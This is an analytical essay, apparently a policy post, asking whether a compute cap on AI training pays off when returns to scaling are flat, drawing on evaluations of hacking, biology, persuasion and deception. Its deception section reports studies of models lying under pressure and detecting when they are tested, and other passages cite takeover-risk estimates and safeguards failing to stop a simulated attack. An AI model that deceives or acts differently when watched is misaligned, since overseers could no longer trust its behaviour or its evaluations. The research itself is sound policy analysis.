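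The argument from equal likelihood also has a weakness: its answer depends on the scale. An improvement in reliability from 99 to 99.5 percent per step covers half a point on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, so it has a 0.5 percent chance of crossing a randomly placed threshold. On a scale of task length with 20 doublings, from one step to about a million, the same improvement covers one doubling, so the chance is 5 percent. Neither scale is obviously right, but if someone uses the same one for benefits and dangers, the choice affects both equally.

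### Is there a danger threshold just ahead?

Developers' safety tests could give a reason to expect a small gain in capability to bring a large jump in danger. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks models' abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in 2025, its safety advisers concluded that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of them.

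In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was too great a cybersecurity threat to release to the public. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* is skeptical of such announcements but grants that there was probably some truth to this one. The two companies use different criteria, so their verdicts aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that models went from below one company's threshold to worrying another within about a year.

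This shows that models do cross thresholds, but not that a small gain was enough, since capability rose a great deal that year. A developer also sets its threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, so a model just above the threshold need not be much more dangerous than one just below. Once a model has crossed a danger threshold, a cap on larger models can't take the dangerous ability away. Test results therefore support a cap most strongly when they show models just below a threshold that matters.

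Pachocki's expectation about loss is more specific. KIberblick lists the abilities that he associates with each level on OpenAI's internal code:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | usable chain-of-thought reasoning |
| below 0.8 | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | breakthroughs on open mathematical problems |
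| 0.68 to 0.70 | further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Going from a loss of 0.76 to the last window would raise the typical probability of the right token only from 47 to about 50 percent, and would take five or six months at the rate of improvement since February 2026. Pachocki thinks something like the run of mathematical results could happen in AI research, perhaps as early as 2027.

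Pachocki reaches the window by extrapolating from recent progress and doesn't name a particular ability that should appear there. The extrapolation is a reason to expect new abilities in general, including useful ones. The advances below 0.8 included both mathematics and cybersecurity. The window would favor a cap under flat returns only if it held more danger relative to benefit than the rest of the scale, and nothing in the published figures shows that it does.

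His expectation also fits poorly with flat returns. If a small fall in loss brings transformative abilities, then capability rises steeply as loss falls. Returns to compute could then be flat only if more compute no longer lowered the loss much, and OpenAI's recent loss curve gives little support for that. Anyone who wants a cap because of what may appear at 0.68 should therefore expect it to sacrifice large benefits as well as add a lot of safety.

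Pachocki also points out that small improvements in the loss would correspond to large jumps when the loss is close to its unknown floor. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the reducible loss if the floor is 0.6, but removes only 17 percent of it if the floor is 0.3.

### Can anyone predict which ability comes next?

Pachocki writes of the unknown abilities in that window that "we may not be testing for them today". Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, says that no one predicted where on OpenAI's curve each ability would appear. It is easy to match abilities to levels of loss afterward, but predicting them is harder, and no such list has yet done so correctly.

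It can be hard to tell when an ability arrived, even afterward. The Intrinsic Perspective discusses which earlier versions of a new model could, with the right prompting, have solved a mathematical problem that the new model solved. Some earlier version certainly couldn't have, but nobody knows which. A harmful ability could likewise exist in a released model for months before anyone elicits it. The threshold for that ability would then lie below the cap, so the cap couldn't prevent it.

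A model can also cross a threshold through reasoning training alone, with no change in loss. Danger can also rise without any gain in capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and that there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

If no one can say where a danger threshold lies, it is reasonable to assume that it is about equally likely to lie anywhere across a range of capability levels. A cap that costs little because it prevents only a small gain in capability is then also unlikely to keep a model from crossing the threshold, so it adds little safety. Unpredictability alone is therefore no reason to think that a cap under flat returns adds much safety relative to its cost. It does mean that any gain in capability could lead to disaster, which matters to people who consider the harm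 extreme, but they have a case for a cap whether returns are flat or steep.

Better measurement could help forecast a jump in danger. If a model is 99.5 percent reliable per step, it would complete a harmful project of 1,000 steps only 0.7 percent of the time. Evaluators who count only completed projects might conclude that the danger is remote. Evaluators who measure single steps could calculate that cutting the error rate by three-quarters would raise the success rate to 29 percent. With such a forecast, governments could set a cap just below a known danger, which could prevent a great deal of harm at little cost, even under flat returns. However, the forecast would have to come from tests that show what models can really do, and Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

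## Do the benefits and the dangers come from the same abilities?

The calculations so far use one index of capability for both benefit and harm. Suppose instead that U measures useful ability and D measures dangerous ability. If a cap lowers them by ΔU and ΔD points, then

benefit forgone = b × ΔU

harm avoided = h × ΔD,

where b is the benefit per point of U and h the harm per point of D. The table keeps the earlier values, 20 for b and 30 for h.

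| | Useful points withheld | Dangerous points withheld | Benefit forgone | Harm avoided | Net value before enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow equally | 1 | 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Danger grows faster | 1 | 8 | 20 | 240 | 220 |
| Usefulness grows faster | 8 | 1 | 160 | 30 | −130 |

With these values, the cap is worthwhile before enforcement costs if ΔD / ΔU exceeds two-thirds. In the second row, returns are flat only for useful ability, so the cap improves safety a lot while giving up little benefit, as its supporters hope. Society loses a lot of benefit for little safety in the third row, where returns are flat only for dangerous ability.

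A general capability index would look flat in both of the first two rows, because researchers build such indexes mainly from tasks that people want done. Anyone who concludes from a flat index that a cap would prevent little danger is therefore assuming that D moves with U. D and U can also diverge when returns to useful ability are steep, but a cap would then give up a lot of useful ability.

### Test scores rise together

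Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was still 0.68 for pairs from different subjects.

Models with more training compute and higher general ability also tend to have more hazardous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. Among the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, the correlation between compute and score was 0.91 for biology, 0.86 for cybersecurity and 0.83 for chemistry. The test scores correlated about as strongly with a general score drawn from 12 ordinary benchmarks.

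But a correlation doesn't show which row of the table is right. It would be perfect if dangerous ability rose by 8 points for every point of useful ability, and also if the figures were reversed. These results make it unlikely that hazardous knowledge stays flat as models improve, but they don't show whether dangerous or useful ability grows faster.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons that benchmark scores move together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so developers can't raise one skill without the rest. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The second-largest pattern in the scores gives some support to the contingent view. Claude models did well at operating computers but less well at vision and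 advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic has chosen to work on.

U and D can diverge more easily in a contingent world, though probably not in the direction that favors a cap. Developers pay for skills they can sell, and few customers want the ability to attack power grids. Dangerous skills would then lag behind useful ones, except where the two overlap. They overlap most in programming, and developers spend a great deal on it.

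### Cyberattacks

The best measurements of pace come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates how long security experts would need for each of AISI's hacking tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using METR's data.

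That is about 2.6 doublings a year for hacking and 2.9 for software work. If a doubling counts as one point on either index, ΔD / ΔU is about 0.9. A cap that slowed both in proportion would then avert 1.3 units of harm for each unit of benefit lost, compared with 1.5 if both grew equally fast. To match the eight-to-one case, the length of hacking tasks would have had to double every 16 days.

These estimates are rough because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which used ten professional security experts, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. None of these estimates is close to eight to one. But they all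 measure progress over time, so they combine the effects of compute and better methods.

Mythos is the strongest candidate for a jump in danger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Given two hours per task, Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, succeeded on 15. A second test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos took full control of the engine in 21 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the standard tools.

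A tenfold rise in successful attacks looks like the second row of the table. Whether it is depends on how much useful ability rose at the same time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several models on both kinds of task for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
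|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Translating programs into another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Mythos scores 19 points higher than Opus 4.8 at writing exploits, and also 19 points higher at translating programs, a useful task that is still hard. It gains only 2 points on science questions, but all four models are near the top of that test and have little room to improve. Much of the apparent gap between dangerous and useful gains therefore comes from comparing exploit writing with a test that is too easy for these models.

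GPT-5.5 and Mythos are about equally good at translating programs, but Mythos scores 16 points higher on writing exploits. So models with similar software ability can differ in how well they write exploits. Mythos isn't better at hacking in general, since GPT-5.5 scores higher on the security puzzles. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos specifically to write exploits and attributes the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. How much of those gains came from training compute isn't public.

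For cyberattacks, dangerous ability grows with general capability, at roughly the same pace as useful software skills. The safety a compute cap provides therefore still roughly matches the benefits it gives up, whether returns to scaling are flat or steep.

### Biology

The 2024 correlations show that biological knowledge also rises with training compute. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It is harder to determine how much this knowledge helps someone without scientific training.

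AI models help novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

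The results were different for laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week study. They randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the rest access to the internet only. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The main goal was to complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

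Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and the AI group got further on nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

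Both experiments compare AI with no AI rather than a larger model with a smaller one, so they don't measure how much danger one more unit of compute adds. Together they suggest that manual skill limits what a novice can do. If so, a better model may add less danger than its test scores imply. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a model that no longer makes mistakes about DNA sequences could help much more.

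Useful research needs the same laboratory work. The virus that participants tried to produce, for example, belongs to a type that gene therapy uses to carry DNA into cells. But most of the people who could use a better model for good already have the manual skills, while the novices that policymakers worry about do not. As models improve, useful ability should therefore grow faster than the novices' dangerous ability, until robots or better instruction replace the missing skills. This does not apply to an attacker with a trained team, which already has those skills.

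Some dangerous models may also fall below a compute cap. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, point out that specialized models of how viruses interact with their hosts could help someone make a weapon even if they were trained with little compute.

### Political persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest case of a dangerous ability with flat returns to size. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages about ten American political issues, written by 24 models, on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly.

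Because conversations persuade people more than written messages do, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models debate political issues with 76,977 British adults and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. By the fitted line, a developer would need about 160 times the training compute to gain 3.5 points.

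A cap would do little about this. Hackenburg and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to train under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of the older GPT-4o. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o, so a cap in force from the start would have made the method harder to copy.

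Useful abilities seem to gain more from size than persuasion does. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o on general capability, yet it was less persuasive than the newer version of GPT-4o. This is the case in the third row of the table, where a cap on compute withholds a good deal of useful ability and hardly any persuasive power. Persuasion has good uses too, such as convincing people to get vaccinated. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so the harmful form of persuasion is partly separate from the useful one.

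### Deception

To deceive people, a model needs both the ability and the tendency to do so, and *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes the two. Newer models are better at tasks that require them to create a false belief, and this ability should keep growing with size and data. In most experiments, though, the instructions give the model a reason to deceive, so a high score doesn't mean that it has formed the goal of deceiving by itself.

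The tendency to lie depends much more on how developers train a model than on how much compute they use. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, pressured models to make a false statement, then asked neutral questions to find out what they believed. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Yet GPT-4.5, with an estimated five or six times the compute of GPT-4o, lied in 43.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4o in 44.5 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27 percent and Grok 2 in 63 percent, a far larger gap than the one between the two OpenAI models.

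*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), by contrast, found less deception in larger open models, using harmless prompts that put no pressure on the model. Size accounted for only about a third of the variation, and new versions of a model sometimes deceived more than the old ones and sometimes less. *LH-Deception* (2025) tested 11 leading models on long simulated jobs with a supervisor. Deception increased with pressure. It also varied between models, probably partly because they were trained differently.

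A model that can tell when someone is testing it could hide its tendencies, so this ability is itself dangerous. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability rises predictably with size across 15 models, but it left out the Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included them and found no steady rise. It measured how well a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity whether the model was in a test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score went up and down with size among the Qwen models, and fell from 0.76 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 2 models to 0.59 for the largest. A steady rise would have been a reason to use a cap to keep models small.

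Even if training compute has little effect on models' tendency to deceive, the harm from deception grows with ability, because people trust more capable models with more important work. A compute cap would therefore limit both usefulness and danger, while better post-training could reduce the danger without making models less useful.

### Dual use and defense

Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix the flaw or exploit it. Beneficial and harmful skills also overlap in biology and persuasion, though less completely. This overlap is a strong objection to the second row of the table, because if the same skill appears in both indexes, ΔD can't be eight times ΔU. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that defenders need AI agents with offensive skills, partly to learn how future attackers will work.

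Equal skill doesn't guarantee equal consequences, though. Suppose the people who maintain a set of programs can repair 100 flaws a month. A model that finds 80 helps them repair all 80. A model that finds 200 leaves 100 they can't repair, and attackers with a similar model can find those too. More skill therefore brings mostly benefit until the model finds 100 flaws a month, and mostly danger after that. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that models are discovering flaws in real software faster and faster, and that defenders may not be able to repair them in time. The danger would then outgrow the benefit even though the abilities behind them were the same. Models that also write and test the repairs would shift the balance back toward benefit.

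A cap can therefore prevent protective uses as well as dangerous ones. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos but gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar skill to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which would give defenders that long to find and repair flaws first.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain this lead in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Cheaper chips and better methods let small developers reach a given capability later and at lower cost, but they also let the largest developers go further. The largest developers therefore discover a dangerous ability first, and can use their more advanced models to protect against the weaker ones that follow.

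A binding cap stops the leaders at the limit while everyone else continues toward it. A developer that starts with a hundredth of the permitted compute and quadruples its compute every year reaches the limit in a little over three years. By then the leaders have no advantage in compute, though they may still have better methods. Without a cap the lead would last longer, but new dangers would also keep appearing for longer. Whether the longer lead matters more than the new dangers depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues think defenders could do well in cybersecurity, while biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker.

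The calculation should include the lost protection. In the first row of the table, a cap forgoes 20 of benefit and avoids 30 of harm. If the model it prevents would have reduced the harm from existing models by 10, the cap avoids only 20 of harm on balance and breaks even before enforcement costs. Faster vaccine development could account for some of that 10, because it would limit the damage from attacks as well as natural epidemics. It would account for less if clinical trials and manufacturing, rather than vaccine design, take most of the time.

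### Existing models keep spreading

A cap on new training leaves existing models in place, and people will keep finding uses for them and misusing them. The cap therefore prevents only the benefits and risks that new models would have added.

Guthmann asked how much benefit we would lose each year under a generous version of a pause, in which the parameters of today's best models were public and a team could spend perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year on fine-tuning. Guthmann knew of no good estimate, but an illustrative calculation shows what the answer would depend on.

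Suppose existing models would be worth 100 units a year if everyone who could benefit used them, and that the share of possible uses in place grows from 20 percent in the first year to 60 percent in the fifth. Under a cap, society gets 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 units, or 200 in total. If new models would make every use 10 percent more valuable each year without the cap, the total would be 281, so society forgoes 81 units under the cap. Of those, 2 fall in the first year and 37 in the fifth. If new models would add only 1 percent a year, society forgoes 7 units over the five years.

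The benefits lost per year start small, because few people use the models yet and the new ones are only slightly better. The loss grows as more people use the models and the new ones improve further. This favors a short pause whether returns are flat or steep, since most of the early growth in value comes from more people using existing models. The calculation leaves out uses that become possible only with a better model, which could make the loss much larger.

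The same arithmetic applies to harm. If misuse of existing models grows from 20 to 60 units a year as more criminals learn to use them, a cap prevents none of that growth. Dangerous abilities also spread from closed models to ones anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI found that the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity. The gap for downloadable models had been 6 to 10 months in 2025. General capability spreads at about the same pace. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

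British and American government testers also assessed Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model released in July 2026, on a simulated network attack. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Nobody can recall Kimi K3 itself, but a cap could keep its successors from catching up with those closed models, provided governments set it below the compute needed to match them.

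Attackers can also get more out of a model by running it longer. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rose steadily each time inference compute was multiplied, with no sign of leveling off. Under any cap on training, the same model therefore becomes both more useful and more dangerous as computation gets cheaper.

### What would count as evidence of divergence?

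Researchers need models that differ in training compute and little else to find out whether a cap would reduce danger more than usefulness. Hackenburg and colleagues came close in 2025 by giving a set of open base models identical post-training. Among those models, ten times the compute added 1.8 points of persuasion, with a fairly narrow margin of error. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was 0.3 points, with a margin of error too wide to rule out either no effect or one similar to that in the first group. The same design would work for hacking and biology, but it would need models near the frontier, which only the developers have.

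Each dangerous task would also need an equally hard useful task for comparison, with neither score close to its maximum. Task length provides a common scale, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already compares the lengths of tasks that models can complete in different fields. Suppose ten times the compute doubled the length of the useful programming tasks that models could complete, but multiplied the length of the hacking tasks by eight. If this held across several families of models, a cap would withhold far more dangerous ability than useful ability. A gap between two companies' models, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Mythos, isn't enough to show this.

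Tests of ability would still not show how much harm each added point of ability does. For biology, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial, comparing a larger model with a smaller one instead of AI with no AI. The new trial would have to be much bigger because completion rates are so low. It would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6 to 12 percent. For cybersecurity, researchers could compare how many flaws defenders repair before anyone exploits them across successive models. This would show whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same skill.

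## What does waiting buy when nobody knows how long returns will stay flat?

The calculations so far treat the harm from a model of a given capability as fixed. But a cap also gives researchers time, which they may use to make a model safer before anyone builds it. During the delay, people still face the risks of existing models and go without the benefits of better ones.

### Danger from standing still and from moving on

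In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished risks that accumulate over time from risks posed by a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses asteroid strikes as an example of the first kind, because the danger accumulates for as long as humanity is vulnerable to them. Creating the first superintelligent AI would be a risk of the second kind.

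State hazard is the danger from AI models of a given capability for each month they exist or are in use. Step hazard is the danger from each unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. A cap delays step hazard, but making the same gain after the cap ends carries the same step hazard, and the extra months add state hazard. A cap that only postpones progress can therefore leave society worse off, unless something makes the postponed step safer.

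Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this accounting to argue for speed. They add up state hazard by level of technology instead of by date:

total hazard = sum over all levels of (hazard per year at that level × years spent there).

Faster progress lowers total risk by shortening the time spent at each level of technology, provided that technology eventually makes the world safe. If it never does, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed. Standing still is also risky, since a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year gives humanity a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety. In a newer version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the speed of progress that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may be high.

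Their result depends on what makes safety improve. They give a counterexample in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time, as policies and protective tools improve. After t years that factor is 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14 percent chance of survival. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Slower progress is safer here because protection improves with time rather than with technology.

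The value of waiting under a cap depends on whether protection can improve while capability stands still. Flat returns alone don't determine this. They only mean that capability would have stayed near its present level without the cap, so the cap adds little state hazard and postpones little step hazard.

### How much safety research might do

Gan combines both hazards with the effect of safety research in one equation:

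monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × capability gained that month) × e^(−S).

S is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for aligning and testing models. Each time S increases by 0.69, both hazards halve, for the current model and for all later ones. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

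Gan's illustrative scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, developers use 5 percent of their compute for safety, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75 percent.

Under a learn-first policy, developers spend all their compute on safety for a year while capability stands still, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Because their stock of chips has grown by then, that path takes an eighth of their compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as Gan's central assumption. Customers get no service until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, all of it early on.

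All the important inputs are assumptions. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would cut the risk to 40 percent, which is the AI Futures Project's guess about what strict outside assessment could achieve. At that setting, a month of research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this number, so the scenario is not evidence that safety research works that well.

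The equation does show what the value of a pause depends on. A month's pause reduces the total hazard by about

m × A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of standing still for a month. At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002, so a month removes 0.117, about a twelfth of the total.

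If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the month only adds w. Slowing down can then do harm. In Gan's comparison, one rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research is useless.

Weak safety research also limits what governments can promise. Gan asks when a regulator could guarantee both a low monthly hazard and a delay of no more than a year. In the scenario, the last AI model would pose about 57 times the allowed hazard without any safety knowledge, so researchers must halve the hazard almost six times. If their work is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule in Gan's model can achieve both.

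### What does a cap add if progress has already stalled?

If flat returns have stalled the frontier, safety researchers get extra time even without a cap. Under Gan's figures, a one-year stall with the usual spending on safety cuts the hazard of every later model to 36 percent of its original level. If a cap also moved all the compute for capability research into safety, the hazard would fall to 11 percent. Only the drop from 36 to 11 percent would be due to the cap, and it would happen only if developers used the freed compute for safety. A limit on the size of training runs doesn't require that, and developers could instead use the same chips to serve customers or do more reinforcement learning.

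Governments could also increase safety research without a cap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking the compute for this research from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, developers take it from customers, mostly early on, and no model arrives later than it otherwise would. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services during the 18 months. The rules Gan tested that also slow capability research lower the chance of catastrophe by at most one more percentage point for the same loss to customers.

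Gan finds that when returns are flat, and the pace of capability research responds little to compute, taking compute from that research causes less delay. This makes it a better source of compute for safety. It may already be the better source. In Gan's model, it is when more than 64 percent of compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers, and one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026 put that share at 73 percent or more. This part of the argument that a pause sacrifices little when returns are flat holds up, but it supports a rule about how much compute goes to safety more directly than a cap on training runs.

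With a cap, researchers could also count on the stall lasting. Suppose a stall has a 30 percent chance of ending each year. A project that needs two years has a 49 percent chance of finishing before the stall ends. A cap that governments keep in place would prevent larger training runs from ending the stall early.

A compute cap wouldn't stop better methods from raising capability, or reinforcement learning if the cap covered only pretraining. Capability kept rising in these ways from 2023 to 2025, so flat scaling returns gave safety researchers much less extra time in those years than OpenAI's nearly flat loss curve suggests, and a cap could have guaranteed only part of that time.

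### A cap that binds later is not free insurance

A government that doesn't know when returns will recover might set a cap just above today's largest runs. While returns are flat, developers have little reason to exceed the cap, so it costs almost nothing apart from enforcement. If returns recover, the cap would limit the size of their runs, which seems to protect against a sudden rise in danger.

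But the benefits of larger runs also recover when returns do. In the earlier worked example, a cap under steep returns withheld 10 points of capability, which would have brought 200 of benefit and 300 of harm. If there is a 20 percent chance that returns become steep, the cap forgoes an expected 40 of benefit and avoids an expected 60 of harm. If each point added only 10 of harm instead of 30, the cap would forgo 40 of benefit in expectation but avoid only 20 of harm. In both cases, the ratio of harm avoided to benefit forgone is the same as if returns were certain to become steep.

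Society bears most of the burden of this kind of cap in the same event in which the cap protects it, whether or not returns are flat now. Fire insurance is different because a homeowner pays a small premium every year and receives a large sum after a fire.

### When waiting is worth more than its cost

Irreversible harm changes the comparison if people can learn something before they risk it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists call the version that applies here quasi-option value, which, according to the OECD, requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to gather new information.

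Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner has no particular dislike of risk.

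The same reasoning applies to a cap. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that returns stay flat and more compute brings nothing, a 5 percent chance that it brings a harmful jump worth −1,000, and a 5 percent chance that it brings a good jump worth 600. Suppose also that a year of research under a cap would reveal which case holds, and that waiting a year loses 10 percent of the gain from a good jump.

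| Policy | No jump (90%) | Harmful jump (5%) | Good jump (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | −1,000 | 600 | −20 |
| Permanent cap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year cap, lifted if the jump is good | 0 | 0 | 540 | 27 |

Both caps avoid 50 of expected harm, but the permanent cap gives up 30 of expected benefit and the one-year cap only 3. Giving up less benefit therefore doesn't have to mean less safety, because delaying a benefit for a year loses much less value than giving it up permanently, while avoiding an irreversible harm is worth its full amount.

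This result depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could undo a harmful jump after losing only 100, having no cap would be worth 25, and waiting a year would add just 2.

The year also has to produce fairly reliable evidence. If researchers correctly distinguished a harmful jump from a good one 80 percent of the time, the value of the one-year cap would fall from 27 to 11.6. If they were right less than about 65 percent of the time, governments would do better never to lift the cap.

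All the expected values are proportional to the chance of a jump. If that chance is 1 percent instead of 10, the one-year cap's advantage over no cap falls from 47 to 4.7, less than the enforcement cost of 15 in the earlier example. With that cost, the cap is worthwhile only if the chance of a jump is above about 3 percent. Someone who is almost certain that returns will stay flat can therefore accept the reasoning about option value and still reject the cap.

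Option value also does not always justify waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) model a choice between full development and none. They show that option value is never negative in this kind of model, but that developing immediately can still be right if the immediate benefits are large enough. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognized. But it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

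### What if only training reveals the answer?

The 27 in the example depends on governments being able to learn whether the jump is harmful without training the larger model. If only the training run can show this, they learn nothing from a year under the cap. They then face the same choice as before, between a permanent cap worth 0 and a gamble worth less than 0, so the 27 falls to 0.

Fisher and Hanemann call the two cases independent and dependent learning. Biologists learn independently when they study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. An oil company's learning is dependent if it has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is often the more relevant case in environmental decisions.

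AI probably involves more dependent learning than a forest does. Under a cap, researchers can test existing models for unnoticed abilities and fit scaling curves to small runs to see whether returns are recovering. They would have more trouble finding out what a much better model would do, since they have not predicted new abilities well so far. A year under a cap therefore seems more likely to show whether a jump is coming than whether one would be harmful, and the 27 depends on learning whether the jump would be harmful.

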